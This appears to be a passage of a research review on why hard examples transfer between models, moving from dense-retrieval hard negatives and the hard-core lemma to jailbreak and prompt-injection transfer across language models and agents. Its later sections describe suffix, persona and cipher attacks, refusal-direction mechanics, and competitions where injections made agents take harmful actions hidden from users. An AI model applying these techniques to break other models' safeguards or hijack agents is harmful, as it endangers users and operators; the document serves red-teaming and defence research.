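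The refreshed negatives also produced better search results. The researchers scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none was in the top ten, and averaged the scores. Random negatives gave 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299 and ANCE 0.330. ANCE had the advantage of starting from a retriever already trained on BM25 negatives, but when the researchers trained that same retriever further on a mix of BM25 and random negatives, it scored only 0.306.

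This comparison changes two things at once, because the BM25 negatives were fixed and also came from a word-matching formula rather than a neural network. The 15% overlap therefore mostly measures how little those two kinds of system have in common.

In *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2021) froze the document encodings so that they could quickly find the retriever's true hard negatives at every training step. They compared these with a list that the same retriever had produced and that they refreshed every 5,000 steps. The retriever quickly pushed the listed documents far down its ranking. The overlap between the list and the current hard negatives stayed below 70% even just after a refresh, because training randomly switches off parts of the network at each step, which is enough to change the results. Search quality rose steadily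 when they recomputed the negatives at every step, but with the periodically refreshed list it fluctuated and was mostly worse than with random negatives.

A retriever can reach zero error on a fixed list of irrelevant documents by ranking them below the relevant one, while other irrelevant documents rank above it. In theory, it could do perfectly in training and be almost useless as a search engine. If the engineers recompute the list at every step, zero error means that no irrelevant document outranks a relevant one.

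The evidence so far favours the model view. But Zhan and colleagues then built STAR, which collects hard negatives once, from an earlier retriever, and never refreshes them. It adds a small penalty for errors on random negatives, so that documents outside the collected set cannot rise in the ranking unnoticed. They also built ADORE, which further trains the query encoder of an already trained retriever, using negatives recomputed at every step. The table gives their results on two large sets of queries, using the same kind of score as above, which for documents counts the top 100 results.

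| Negatives used in training | Passages | Documents | Fixed or updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.301 | 0.330 | redrawn at random |
| BM25 | 0.309 | 0.316 | fixed |
| ANCE | 0.338 | 0.377 | refreshed every 10,000 steps |
| STAR | 0.340 | 0.390 | fixed, plus random |
| STAR, then ADORE | 0.347 | 0.405 | recomputed at every step in the second stage |

STAR's fixed list beat ANCE's refreshed one on six of the eight measures that Zhan and colleagues report. The differences on the other two were small and came from test sets of only 43 queries. STAR trained in 33 hours on one graphics processor, while ANCE took 645 hours on four. Recomputing the negatives at every step improved scores by only 0.007 for passages and 0.015 for documents.

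The origin of the list seems to have mattered more than its age. BM25's list and STAR's were both fixed, but STAR's came from a neural retriever. The random negatives probably explain only part of the gap between them, since Xiong and colleagues got 0.311 with BM25 and random negatives together. The refresh rate also made little difference to ANCE's final document scores. These were between 0.59 and 0.61 (on another measure) whether Xiong and colleagues refreshed every 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 steps, though slower refreshes made training less stable.

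Zhan and colleagues chose a fixed list because they had noticed in a pilot experiment that different well-trained retrievers tended to return the same documents in a different order. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the model view, because the hardest document for a query changed from one retriever to another, but the group of documents likely to be hard changed much less. The retrievers in the study all started from the same language model, RoBERTa, so less similar retrievers might have fewer hard documents in common.

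### The hard-core lemma

Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that, under certain conditions, a shared hard set must exist. His theorem, now called the hard-core lemma, comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task requires.

The lemma concerns a function *f* that assigns a yes or no to every string of *n* bits. The models are circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and a circuit's size is its number of gates. Suppose *f* is mildly hard for circuits of size *s*, meaning that every circuit with at most *s* gates is wrong on at least a share *δ* (delta) of the inputs. Then for any small margin *γ* (gamma) there is a single set *H*, containing about a share *δ* of all inputs, on which every circuit below some smaller size *s*′ does little better than guessing, giving the right answer at most ½ + *γ* of the time.

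What makes this surprising is a change in the order of two phrases, "for every circuit" and "there is a set":

$$\text{Assumption:}\quad \forall C\ \ \exists E_C:\ \ C \text{ is wrong on } E_C$$

$$\text{Conclusion:}\quad \exists H\ \ \forall C:\ \ \Pr_{x \in H}\big[C(x) = f(x)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \gamma$$

The assumption allows each circuit *C* to have its own set of failures *E*, which fits the view that hardness belongs to the model. The conclusion is that a single set is hard for all of the smaller circuits at once. In general, the first kind of statement does not imply the second, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one person is everyone's mother.

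The swap works here because a vote among circuits is itself a circuit. In the AdaBoost example, no two of the three rules failed on the same input, so their vote was always right. If the failures of small circuits were scattered like that, a vote among them would be right almost everywhere. But that vote would be a circuit of size *s*, and by assumption no circuit of that size is so accurate. The failures must therefore concentrate on some set of inputs.

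Impagliazzo's paper includes a proof by Noam Nisan that turns this idea into a game, as *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) recounts. One player chooses how to draw inputs, and has to spread the choice over at least a share *δ* of them. The other player chooses a small circuit and scores the probability that it is right. The argument then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that no shared hard set exists. Then however the first player draws the inputs, the second can answer with some circuit that scores at least ½ + *γ*.
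2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first if both players may choose at random. So there is one random mixture of circuits that scores at least ½ + *γ* against every permitted way of drawing inputs.
3. The inputs on which this mixture does no better than chance must make up less than a share *δ*. Otherwise the first player could draw only from those.
4. Pick a few hundred circuits from the mixture (the number depends on *γ* and *δ*) and let them vote. The vote is right on nearly all the other inputs, so its total error is below *δ*.
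5. If the small circuits are small enough, the whole vote fits into *s* gates, which contradicts the assumption.

The minimax theorem in step 2 replaces "for every way of drawing inputs there is a good circuit" with "there is a mixture of circuits that is good for every way of drawing inputs".

Impagliazzo's own proof is different, and *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (Klivans and Servedio) showed that it is a boosting algorithm. *Lecture 21* (Rubinfeld and Forbes, 2012) gives the weights for a version of it. An input has full weight if the vote so far gets it wrong, no weight if the correct side leads by a comfortable margin, and partial weight in between. If some small circuit beat chance by *γ* in every round, the vote would eventually be wrong on fewer than a share *δ* of the inputs, which is impossible. So in some round no small circuit beats chance by *γ*, and the inputs that carry the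 weight in that round are the hard core.

AdaBoost's guarantee and the hard-core lemma are thus two cases of one argument. As long as some rule beats chance on the current weights, the hard examples keep changing and the vote keeps improving. When no rule does, boosting is stuck on examples that are hard for the whole class of rules. Kale (2007) points out in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions* that this use of boosting needs a version that never puts too much weight on any single example. Otherwise, boosting could get stuck on a handful of inputs, too few to form a large hard set.

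### How far the lemma reaches

The lemma supports the prompt view only within a bounded class of models. Its assumption covers circuits up to size *s*, but its conclusion covers only circuits up to a much smaller size, *s*′. In the version with the smallest loss, *s*′ is roughly *sγ*²/log(1/*δ*), according to *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025). If *δ* and *γ* are both 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the shared set is hard only for circuits about 230 times smaller than those in the assumption. Better proofs may not reduce this loss much, because *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (2024) proves that a loss of about this size is unavoidable in some settings.

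For any function on *n* bits, a large enough circuit can give the right answer on every input, if only by using an enormous look-up table, so every hard-core set is easy for a big enough model. The lemma therefore doesn't guarantee that prompts that were hard for last year's model will still be hard for a larger one.

The assumption is also very demanding because it covers every possible circuit up to a certain size, including ones that no training method would ever find. Testing existing language models cannot establish anything like it for language models in general. The lemma is more useful as an explanation of how shared hard sets can arise. If no combination of current models that is practical to run handles a group of prompts, the group probably contains a core that all the models struggle with.

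Even then, a shared hard set does not guarantee shared failures. Suppose *H* makes up 20% of all prompts, and two models are always right outside it and wrong on half of it, so that each fails on 10% of prompts. If their failures within *H* are unrelated, a prompt that broke the first model has a 50% chance of breaking the second, and the lift is 5. But the lemma also allows the two models to give opposite answers everywhere in *H*, in which case exactly one of them is wrong on each prompt there and the lift is 0.

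In the first case, the prompts in *H* that the source model got right are just as likely to break the target as the ones it got wrong. A team that saved only the failures would discard half of its best test prompts, and it couldn't identify that half with only one answer per prompt from one model.

### When the label is wrong

Engineers who use boosting have long known that it copes badly with mislabelled data. Suppose that one of the ten examples in the AdaBoost illustration has the wrong label, and that the first three rules all give the true answer to it, which AdaBoost counts as a mistake. If each rule has an error of 0.3, the example's weight grows from 0.10 to 0.167, then to 0.278, and then to 0.463. The fourth rule must then either give the false answer on this example or have an error of at least 0.463, which is at best slightly better than chance.

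Freund later designed a variant, BrownBoost, that gives up on examples the rules keep getting wrong. It relies on the rules getting correctly labelled examples right often enough that those examples aren't dropped. This can fail, because an extremely hard example with a correct label produces the same record of misses as a mislabelled one. The cap on weights that Kale describes is a more modest remedy. If the weights have to be spread over at least 30% of the ten examples, none can exceed 0.33, which limits the damage the bad example can do.

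Retrieval has the same problem. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, warns that mined hard negatives can include relevant documents that nobody labelled as relevant, and describes systems that try to filter them out. As a retriever improves, an "irrelevant" document at the top of its ranking is more likely to be a good answer. When Xiong and colleagues read ANCE's apparent errors, some of the documents looked sensible to them.

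The labels can also favour older systems. In one test set, human assessors had judged only the documents that earlier search systems ranked in their top ten, and the scoring treated all others as irrelevant. Only 0.2% of the top-ten documents from BM25, an older system, lacked a judgment, compared with 13.3% of those from the newer ANCE. Some of the documents counted as ANCE's failures had therefore never been checked.

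Wrong labels complicate the view that hardness belongs to the model. Mislabelled prompts, like the harmless credit-card question in the safety data of Zhang, Patel and colleagues, can look hard for every model, so they stay in the set through each round of refreshing, and their transfer rate may even rise as the models improve. If 50 of a team's thousand old prompts still break every new model, those 50 may be truly hard or the team may have mislabelled them, and the failure counts look the same in both cases.

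## The view that similar models share their weaknesses

If 50 old prompts still break every new model, a third possible explanation, besides real difficulty and wrong labels, is that the new models all learned the same flaw. Developers train large language models on much of the same web text, fine-tune them by similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. On this view, hardness comes from *features* that models acquire from similar data and training, rather than from the prompt itself or any single model. A feature is a pattern in the input that a model uses to decide how to respond, and a prompt that exploits one should break the models that have learned it but not the others.

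This view would account for results that the other two views cannot easily explain. On this view, two models with equal safety scores can fail on different prompts because they have learned different features, and separately trained retrievers can do badly on the same documents because they started from the same language model. Researchers can test the view by checking whether lift is high between closely related models and falls towards 1 as models become less alike.

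### Features and bugs in image classifiers

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a classifier labels it a cat. Such images are called *adversarial examples*, and many also fool classifiers that the attacker never used. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the alterations contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so an alteration that exploits them fools more than one classifier.

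To test this, the researchers altered images until a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A dog that the network took for a cat went into the new training set as a cat. To a person, the labels looked like mistakes. But a new network trained only on this set classified unaltered images far better than chance. It could only have learned to do this from the invisible patterns. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned the most from these images.

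Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for image alterations that fooled one network but not a group of similar networks. The altered images did not transfer, and a network trained on them with the wrong labels did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some weaknesses are therefore specific to one network and reflect nothing useful in the data.

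The two results are compatible, since Ilyas and colleagues explain why many adversarial examples transfer and Nakkiran shows that others need not. A set of prompts that broke one language model could contain both kinds. That model's responses don't show which prompts will transfer, so a team has to try them on a second model.

### Measuring how alike two language models are

Angell and colleagues ran the main test of this view on language models. They used 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, or about two million in all.

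They also needed a measure of how similar two models are. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, which changes from layer to layer. The lists from two models can have different lengths, and the same position can mean different things, so comparing them number by number is useless. The researchers instead compared which prompts each model treats as alike:

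1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and record each instruction's representation about 80% of the way through the model's layers.
2. For each instruction, find the 100 others with the closest representations. These are its nearest neighbours in that model.
3. Count the neighbour links that appear in both models and divide by the number that appear in at least one.

If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two models' sets of links, the similarity is

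$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

A similarity of 0.28 means about 44 of an instruction's 100 neighbours, on average, are the same in both models. By chance, only one would be. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 common neighbours. The researchers chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship they report is probably somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

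To measure transfer, they tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it breaks the target. They counted the target as broken if any of its ten responses scored at least 0.5. Their measure, the *transfer AUROC*, is the chance that a random prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that didn't, with a tie counting as half. At 0.5, the source's failures give no information about the target's, much like a lift of 1, and at 1 they separate the target's failures from its successes perfectly. Unlike the transfer rate, the AUROC doesn't rise simply because the target fails more often. For each pair of models, the researchers averaged the AUROCs from the two directions.

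No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that similarity matters more as models grow, because only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and three of the six models are Llamas with 70 billion parameters.

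One possible explanation for the strong transfer between dissimilar models is that hardness belongs to the prompt. Some types of attack among the 10,329 prompts work on many models, while others work on few. Roughly the same types will therefore work on any two models, which raises the AUROC even if the models have no particular weakness in common. Zhang, Patel and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap when they predicted one company's failures from those of other companies. Calculating the AUROC separately within each type of attack would remove much of this effect.

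Someone in Angell's audience raised another objection: when a Llama model learns to refuse, its representations of harmless prompts would hardly change, but its response to harmful ones would change completely. Angell agreed that such counterexamples are possible, but said that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass, because the similarity measure then has nothing to do with refusals. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the objection. All 20 models had already gone through safety training, so the finding that very similar models always share weaknesses may not hold when one has had much more of this training than the other.

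### Persona attacks and ciphers

The 2026 version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also compares persona attacks, which present a harmful request as part of a story, a role or an expert's work, with cipher attacks, which scramble or encode it. Persona attacks transferred far more often. The paper's explanation is that they use ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while cipher attacks depend on quirks of a particular model.

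Persona attacks may have a high transfer rate simply because they work on most models, as with the requests that broke both Llama 2 and Vicuna. Angell said that persona attacks were also the most successful overall, and that a model may misunderstand a scrambled request and give an answer the attacker can't use. The comparison would support the similarity view more strongly if persona attacks also had the higher lift.

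Even persona attacks don't always succeed or fail by model family. One well-known role-play jailbreak worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and poorly on the others. Angell recalled that it broke Qwen 2.5 7B and the Gemma 2 models, which come from a different company.

### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity and measured the effect on transfer. They took three pairs of models, each from two different families, and trained the smaller model in each pair (the *student*) to imitate the larger one (the *teacher*). Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

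Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Training on harmless answers alone tends to destroy a model's safeguards, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written in reply to openly harmful requests. The student never saw how its teacher responds to such requests. An attacker who wants to copy a closed model without alerting the company that runs it would be in the same position.

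The similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Some of this gain may be specific to the prompts, because the instructions for training and for measuring similarity both came from Alpaca, a public collection. When the researchers trained one Llama model on another's answers, similarity hardly changed, perhaps because the two were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

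They then measured how well the jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked on the teacher. Transfer rose in all three pairs, whichever cut-off they used for "strong". The gains were small for the two pairs of smaller models and larger for Gemma and its student. They also ran an automated search for new attacks on each student before and after the training. The attacks found on the trained student always transferred better. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% for a larger pair and greater still for the largest.

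These results show that the training increased transfer, but similarity may not be the cause. In the first test, the teacher and the prompts stayed the same, so transfer could rise only through a change in which prompts were strong on the student. For example, if 1,000 prompts break the student at first and 300 of them also break the teacher, the transfer rate is 30%. If training then makes the student resist 400 of the other 700, the rate rises to 50%, even though no additional prompts break the teacher.

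Something like this happened with the role-play jailbreak. It was very strong on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average score near 0.9, and weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to refuse it. Angell found this more interesting than the rise in transfer, because Qwen seemed to have picked up some of Llama's safety from answers that had nothing to do with safety.

The student may have acquired its teacher's particular strengths and weaknesses, as the similarity view predicts. Or it may have become harder to break in general, partly because of the 5,120 refusals, so that only attacks that work on many models could still break it. A listener asked whether the new resistance came from the teacher or from the extra training, and Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. A test could compare how well attacks found on the student before and after its training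 work on a third, unrelated model. If the later attacks transferred better to that model too, similarity to the teacher would not be the main cause.

The timing is also puzzling, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer curves had a different shape. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while an attack's success depends on the whole model.

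### The refusal direction

Overall similarity between models gives little idea of what an attack does inside them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studies the mechanism of one type of attack, the adversarial suffix. This is a short, nonsensical string, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it.

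Their analysis uses the *refusal direction*, which Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Take a model's representations of many harmful prompts and of many harmless ones at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result *v* is a direction in the model's space of representations. If researchers add it to the representation of a harmless prompt, the model tends to refuse, and if they remove it from that of a harmful prompt, the model tends to comply. Ball and colleagues used it to define three quantities, where *a*(*p*) is the representation of a request *p* and *s* is a suffix:

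- *Refusal connectivity* is how far the request alone points in the refusal direction, ⟨*a*(*p*), *v*⟩. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is larger the more two lists of numbers point the same way.
- *Suffix push* is how much the suffix reduces that value, ⟨*a*(*p*), *v*⟩ − ⟨*a*(*p* + *s*), *v*⟩.
- *Orthogonal shift* is the size of the change that the suffix causes at right angles to the refusal direction.

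For each of four models, the researchers used the search to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions. They then tried every suffix on the 99 questions it wasn't designed for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
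|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Only suffix push clearly raised the odds in every model, multiplying them by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by about 37 in Llama 2. High refusal connectivity lowered the odds, most of all in Vicuna, which answers some harmful questions even without a suffix. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, raising the odds in some models and lowering them in others.

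Similarity in meaning between the new question and the original one explained less than 5% of the variation in success in every model. This makes sense if a suffix works mainly by weakening refusal, because the subject of the question, such as fraud or weapons, would then matter little. Some suffixes even failed on their original question but worked on others. A team that wants a varied set of hard cases therefore can't rely on covering many subjects, because one weakness can account for failures in all of them.

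Ball and colleagues also tested the mechanism by changing the suffix search and the wording of the questions. When they made the search favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but it fell to 0.9% when they gave this goal too much weight. Rewording questions so that they pointed less in the refusal direction helped attacks only slightly, with correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. The refusal direction is evidently part of the mechanism, but these effects are small enough that other factors could matter a great deal.

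These results concern transfer between questions within a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only with Qwen and Llama 3.2. Suffixes from Llama that pushed harder against refusal worked more often on Qwen, as the account predicts. Almost nothing transferred from Qwen to Llama, perhaps because Llama is more robust, so the analysis found no reliable effects in that case. To break a second model in the same way, a suffix must also push against that model's refusal direction. Similar safety training could make this likely, but a test on one pair of small models can't establish it.

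Researchers also disagree about whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken other classes with different wording, which suggests a common mechanism. Angell suspects that there are several mechanisms, and that suffixes suppress refusal while persona attacks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. If Angell is right, two models could share one of these weaknesses but not the other, which a single similarity score would not show. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that such a score may also matter more for attacks on internal representations than for attacks through ordinary text.

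### Pushing representations apart

If similar representations cause attacks to transfer between models, making the representations less similar should prevent it. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea. They first tested whether suffix attacks transferred more often between more similar models. Within model families they did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between similarity and transfer. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same reversal.

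The simple version of the similarity view does not predict this. One possible explanation is that Wertheizer and colleagues measured attack success rates, which depend heavily on how weak the target is. If the more robust models in their sample happened to be the ones most similar to models from other families, the correlation would be negative even if similarity does increase shared weakness. But the same problem could have inflated the 0.91 correlation within families.

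Their defence trains a small add-on to a model's weights to push its representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second model, the *anchor*, whose weights stay fixed. The training uses only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. The researchers defended five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 2,000 suffix attacks generated on 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any defended model. Before the defence, 36% had succeeded on Mistral 7B.

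Wertheizer and colleagues regard the separation of representations as the core of the defence, but the low attack success rates may not confirm this. Training for separation alone, at the strength needed for full protection, almost stopped attacks from working. It also degraded the model's answers to ordinary questions, and a model that produces gibberish can't give harmful help. They added other training goals to prevent this degradation. One of these moves the representations of harmful prompts towards refusal, which could make attacks less successful on its own, however similar the two models remained.

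The defended models also resisted attacks that the researchers had designed directly against them, with success rates falling in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack. The source and target are the same model in these tests, so a defended model's difference from other models can't explain its resistance. General robustness is the more natural explanation. The protection was uneven. An attack that rewords the request in plain language still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 50% before the defence. This attack is closer to the persona attacks that transferred best in the study by Angell and colleagues than to the suffixes that the defence mostly stopped.

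Transfer rose when Angell and colleagues made models more alike and fell when Wertheizer and colleagues made them less alike. These results seem consistent, but both groups also trained their models to refuse, so neither experiment isolates the effect of similarity. A cleaner test would train several copies of a model to refuse equally often while varying their similarity to the source model. It would also help to know whether the defence protects best against attacks from source models that resemble the anchor.

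### From small open models to frontier systems

Angell and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used none above 13 billion. All of these models came out in 2023 or 2024, and none is close to today's best systems. Measuring similarity in this way requires access to a model's internal representations, so only the companies that own closed models can do it for them.

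Frontier models may share more weaknesses than these small ones. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, at least on knowledge questions. Some researchers also think models' representations converge as the models improve, a conjecture known as the platonic representation hypothesis. The tighter correlation that Angell and colleagues found among their larger models fits this, though it is based on few models.

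Safety work can give similar models different weaknesses. Companies train new models on attacks that broke the old ones, so a model and its successor may represent harmless text in almost the same way and still respond differently to those attacks. GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate on prompts that had targeted earlier GPT models may be an example. Separate classifiers around a finished model can also block prompts that would otherwise transfer, and Angell and colleagues recommend them because they don't depend on the model's own representations.

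A similarity score is therefore a poor substitute for trying the prompts when a company has access to both its old and new models. The company can measure the lift directly by running a random sample of the old pool on both models. The score is more useful for choosing which open models to search for new attacks when the target is expensive to query, provided the company checks some of the results on the target.

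## Whether attacks on robust models also break weaker ones

Attacks often transfer much better in one direction than the other, even though similarity between two models is symmetric. Researchers repeatedly find that attacks that broke a robust model also break weaker ones, while attacks that broke a weak model rarely work on a robust one. If this is a general rule, a team could collect attacks on the most robust model available and reuse them on everything else. The asymmetry doesn't show that robust models fail for deeper reasons than weak ones, because it would appear even if they didn't.

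### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models by placing prompt injections in emails, code files, web pages and similar material. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final message. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

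To measure transfer, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks against each model in each of 41 scenarios. They reran the resulting 2,679 attacks on the 13 models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. Only 44 of the attacks had broken Opus, and these worked on 44% to 81% of tries on every other model. The 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models. Models between these extremes followed the same gradient. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

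Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack must exploit a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that such weaknesses are widespread. On this reading, attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler strategies that robust models resist.

### Attacks that fail on their own source

The researchers also reran each attack on the model it had originally broken, and many of these reruns failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as attacks on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason for the failures is that participants could retry an attack until it worked and then submit it. An attack that works one time in ten can enter the collection this way, and it will fail nine reruns out of ten on average.

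These rerun rates limit how much transfer to expect. If only half of the attacks that broke a model work on it a second time, only half would work on an exact copy. A transfer rate of 45% to an equally robust model would therefore mean that the two share nearly all their weaknesses. The transfer rate to a weaker model can exceed 50%, because an attack that works on the source model half the time may work on the weaker one almost every time.

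The reruns also make Opus look less robust to transferred attacks than it is. About 67 of all the attacks, or 2.5%, worked on Opus. At least 22 of those must have been attacks originally found on Opus that worked again. So at most 1.7% of the attacks found on other models broke Opus.

### An earlier competition and a common pool

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier, larger competition that Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants could message the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. Again, attacks that worked on more robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best, and less robust models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on many other models. The paper concludes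 that transfer is a useful proxy for an attack's strength, which is a more modest claim than its successor makes.

Attacks generally worked best on the model that participants had designed them for, which doesn't fit a single scale of strength. If each prompt had one fixed difficulty, an attack designed for a robust model should work at least as well on every weaker one. Some attacks were evidently tailored to their original target. The same paper also found that models from one developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar vulnerabilities.

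In both competitions, each model had its own collection of attacks, which makes the transfer rates hard to compare. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, avoided this by running the same 630 tests on six models. The tests combined 18 everyday tasks on copies of popular websites with 35 hidden instructions that each tried to persuade the agent to click a planted button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of the tests and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones, and that attackers would benefit from developing attacks against the strongest model.

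### Why the transfer rates must differ

On a common pool, the asymmetry follows from how the transfer rate is defined. Write *n*(A) for the number of prompts that break model A, *n*(B) for the number that break model B, and *n*(AB) for the number that break both. Then

$$\frac{T(A \to B)}{T(B \to A)} = \frac{n(AB)/n(A)}{n(AB)/n(B)} = \frac{n(B)}{n(A)}.$$

The ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the two models' failure rates, whatever caused the failures, because the number of prompts that break both models cancels out.

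In TRAP, 80 injections worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 worked on both. So 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1, and 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. The first transfer rate is 3.4 times the second because DeepSeek-R1 failed 3.4 times as often. The ratio would have been the same if the two models' failures had been unrelated, as with Llama 2 and Vicuna.

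The lift depends on the overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it is about 2.05 in both directions, so the two models tend to fail on the same tests. DeepSeek-R1 fails so often that the lift could not have exceeded 2.3. Across all 15 pairs of models, the lift ranges from about 1.8 to 4.5.

A high lift still doesn't show that the models share a deep weakness. For example, a pool of 1,000 prompts could contain 900 plain prompts, 90 strong ones and 10 very strong ones. Each type has one probability of breaking a weak model and another of breaking a robust one, and within each type the two models fail independently.

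| | Plain | Strong | Very strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of breaking the weak model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Chance of breaking the robust model | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | |
| Expected to break the weak model | 90 | 54 | 9 | 153 |
| Expected to break the robust model | 0 | 1.8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Expected to break both | 0 | 1.08 | 4.5 | 5.58 |

Of the prompts that break the robust model, 5.58/6.8, or about 82%, also break the weak one. Of those that break the weak model, 5.58/153, or about 3.6%, also break the robust one. These figures are much like the competition's, but they don't show that the robust model has a different and more fundamental kind of flaw. The lift is about 5.4 in both directions (0.82/0.153 downward and 0.036/0.0068 upward). All of it comes from the mix of prompt types, because some prompts are stronger than others on both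 models, and among the very strong prompts alone the lift is 1.

In the example, too, prompts that worked once often fail when rerun. If a team takes the prompts that broke the robust model and tries them on it again, only about 37% will work, even though 82% of them break the weak model.

Prompts in a real pool differ in strength for ordinary reasons. In TRAP, buttons worked much better than links, accounting for 77 of the 80 injections that broke GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 that broke DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues alternated the two forms across groups of tasks. If half the tests used buttons, and the two models' failures were unrelated within each form, about 47 injections would have broken both models. The observed number was 71, a lift of only 1.5 over that estimate. Some of the remaining lift may come from similar differences, such as the website or the wording.

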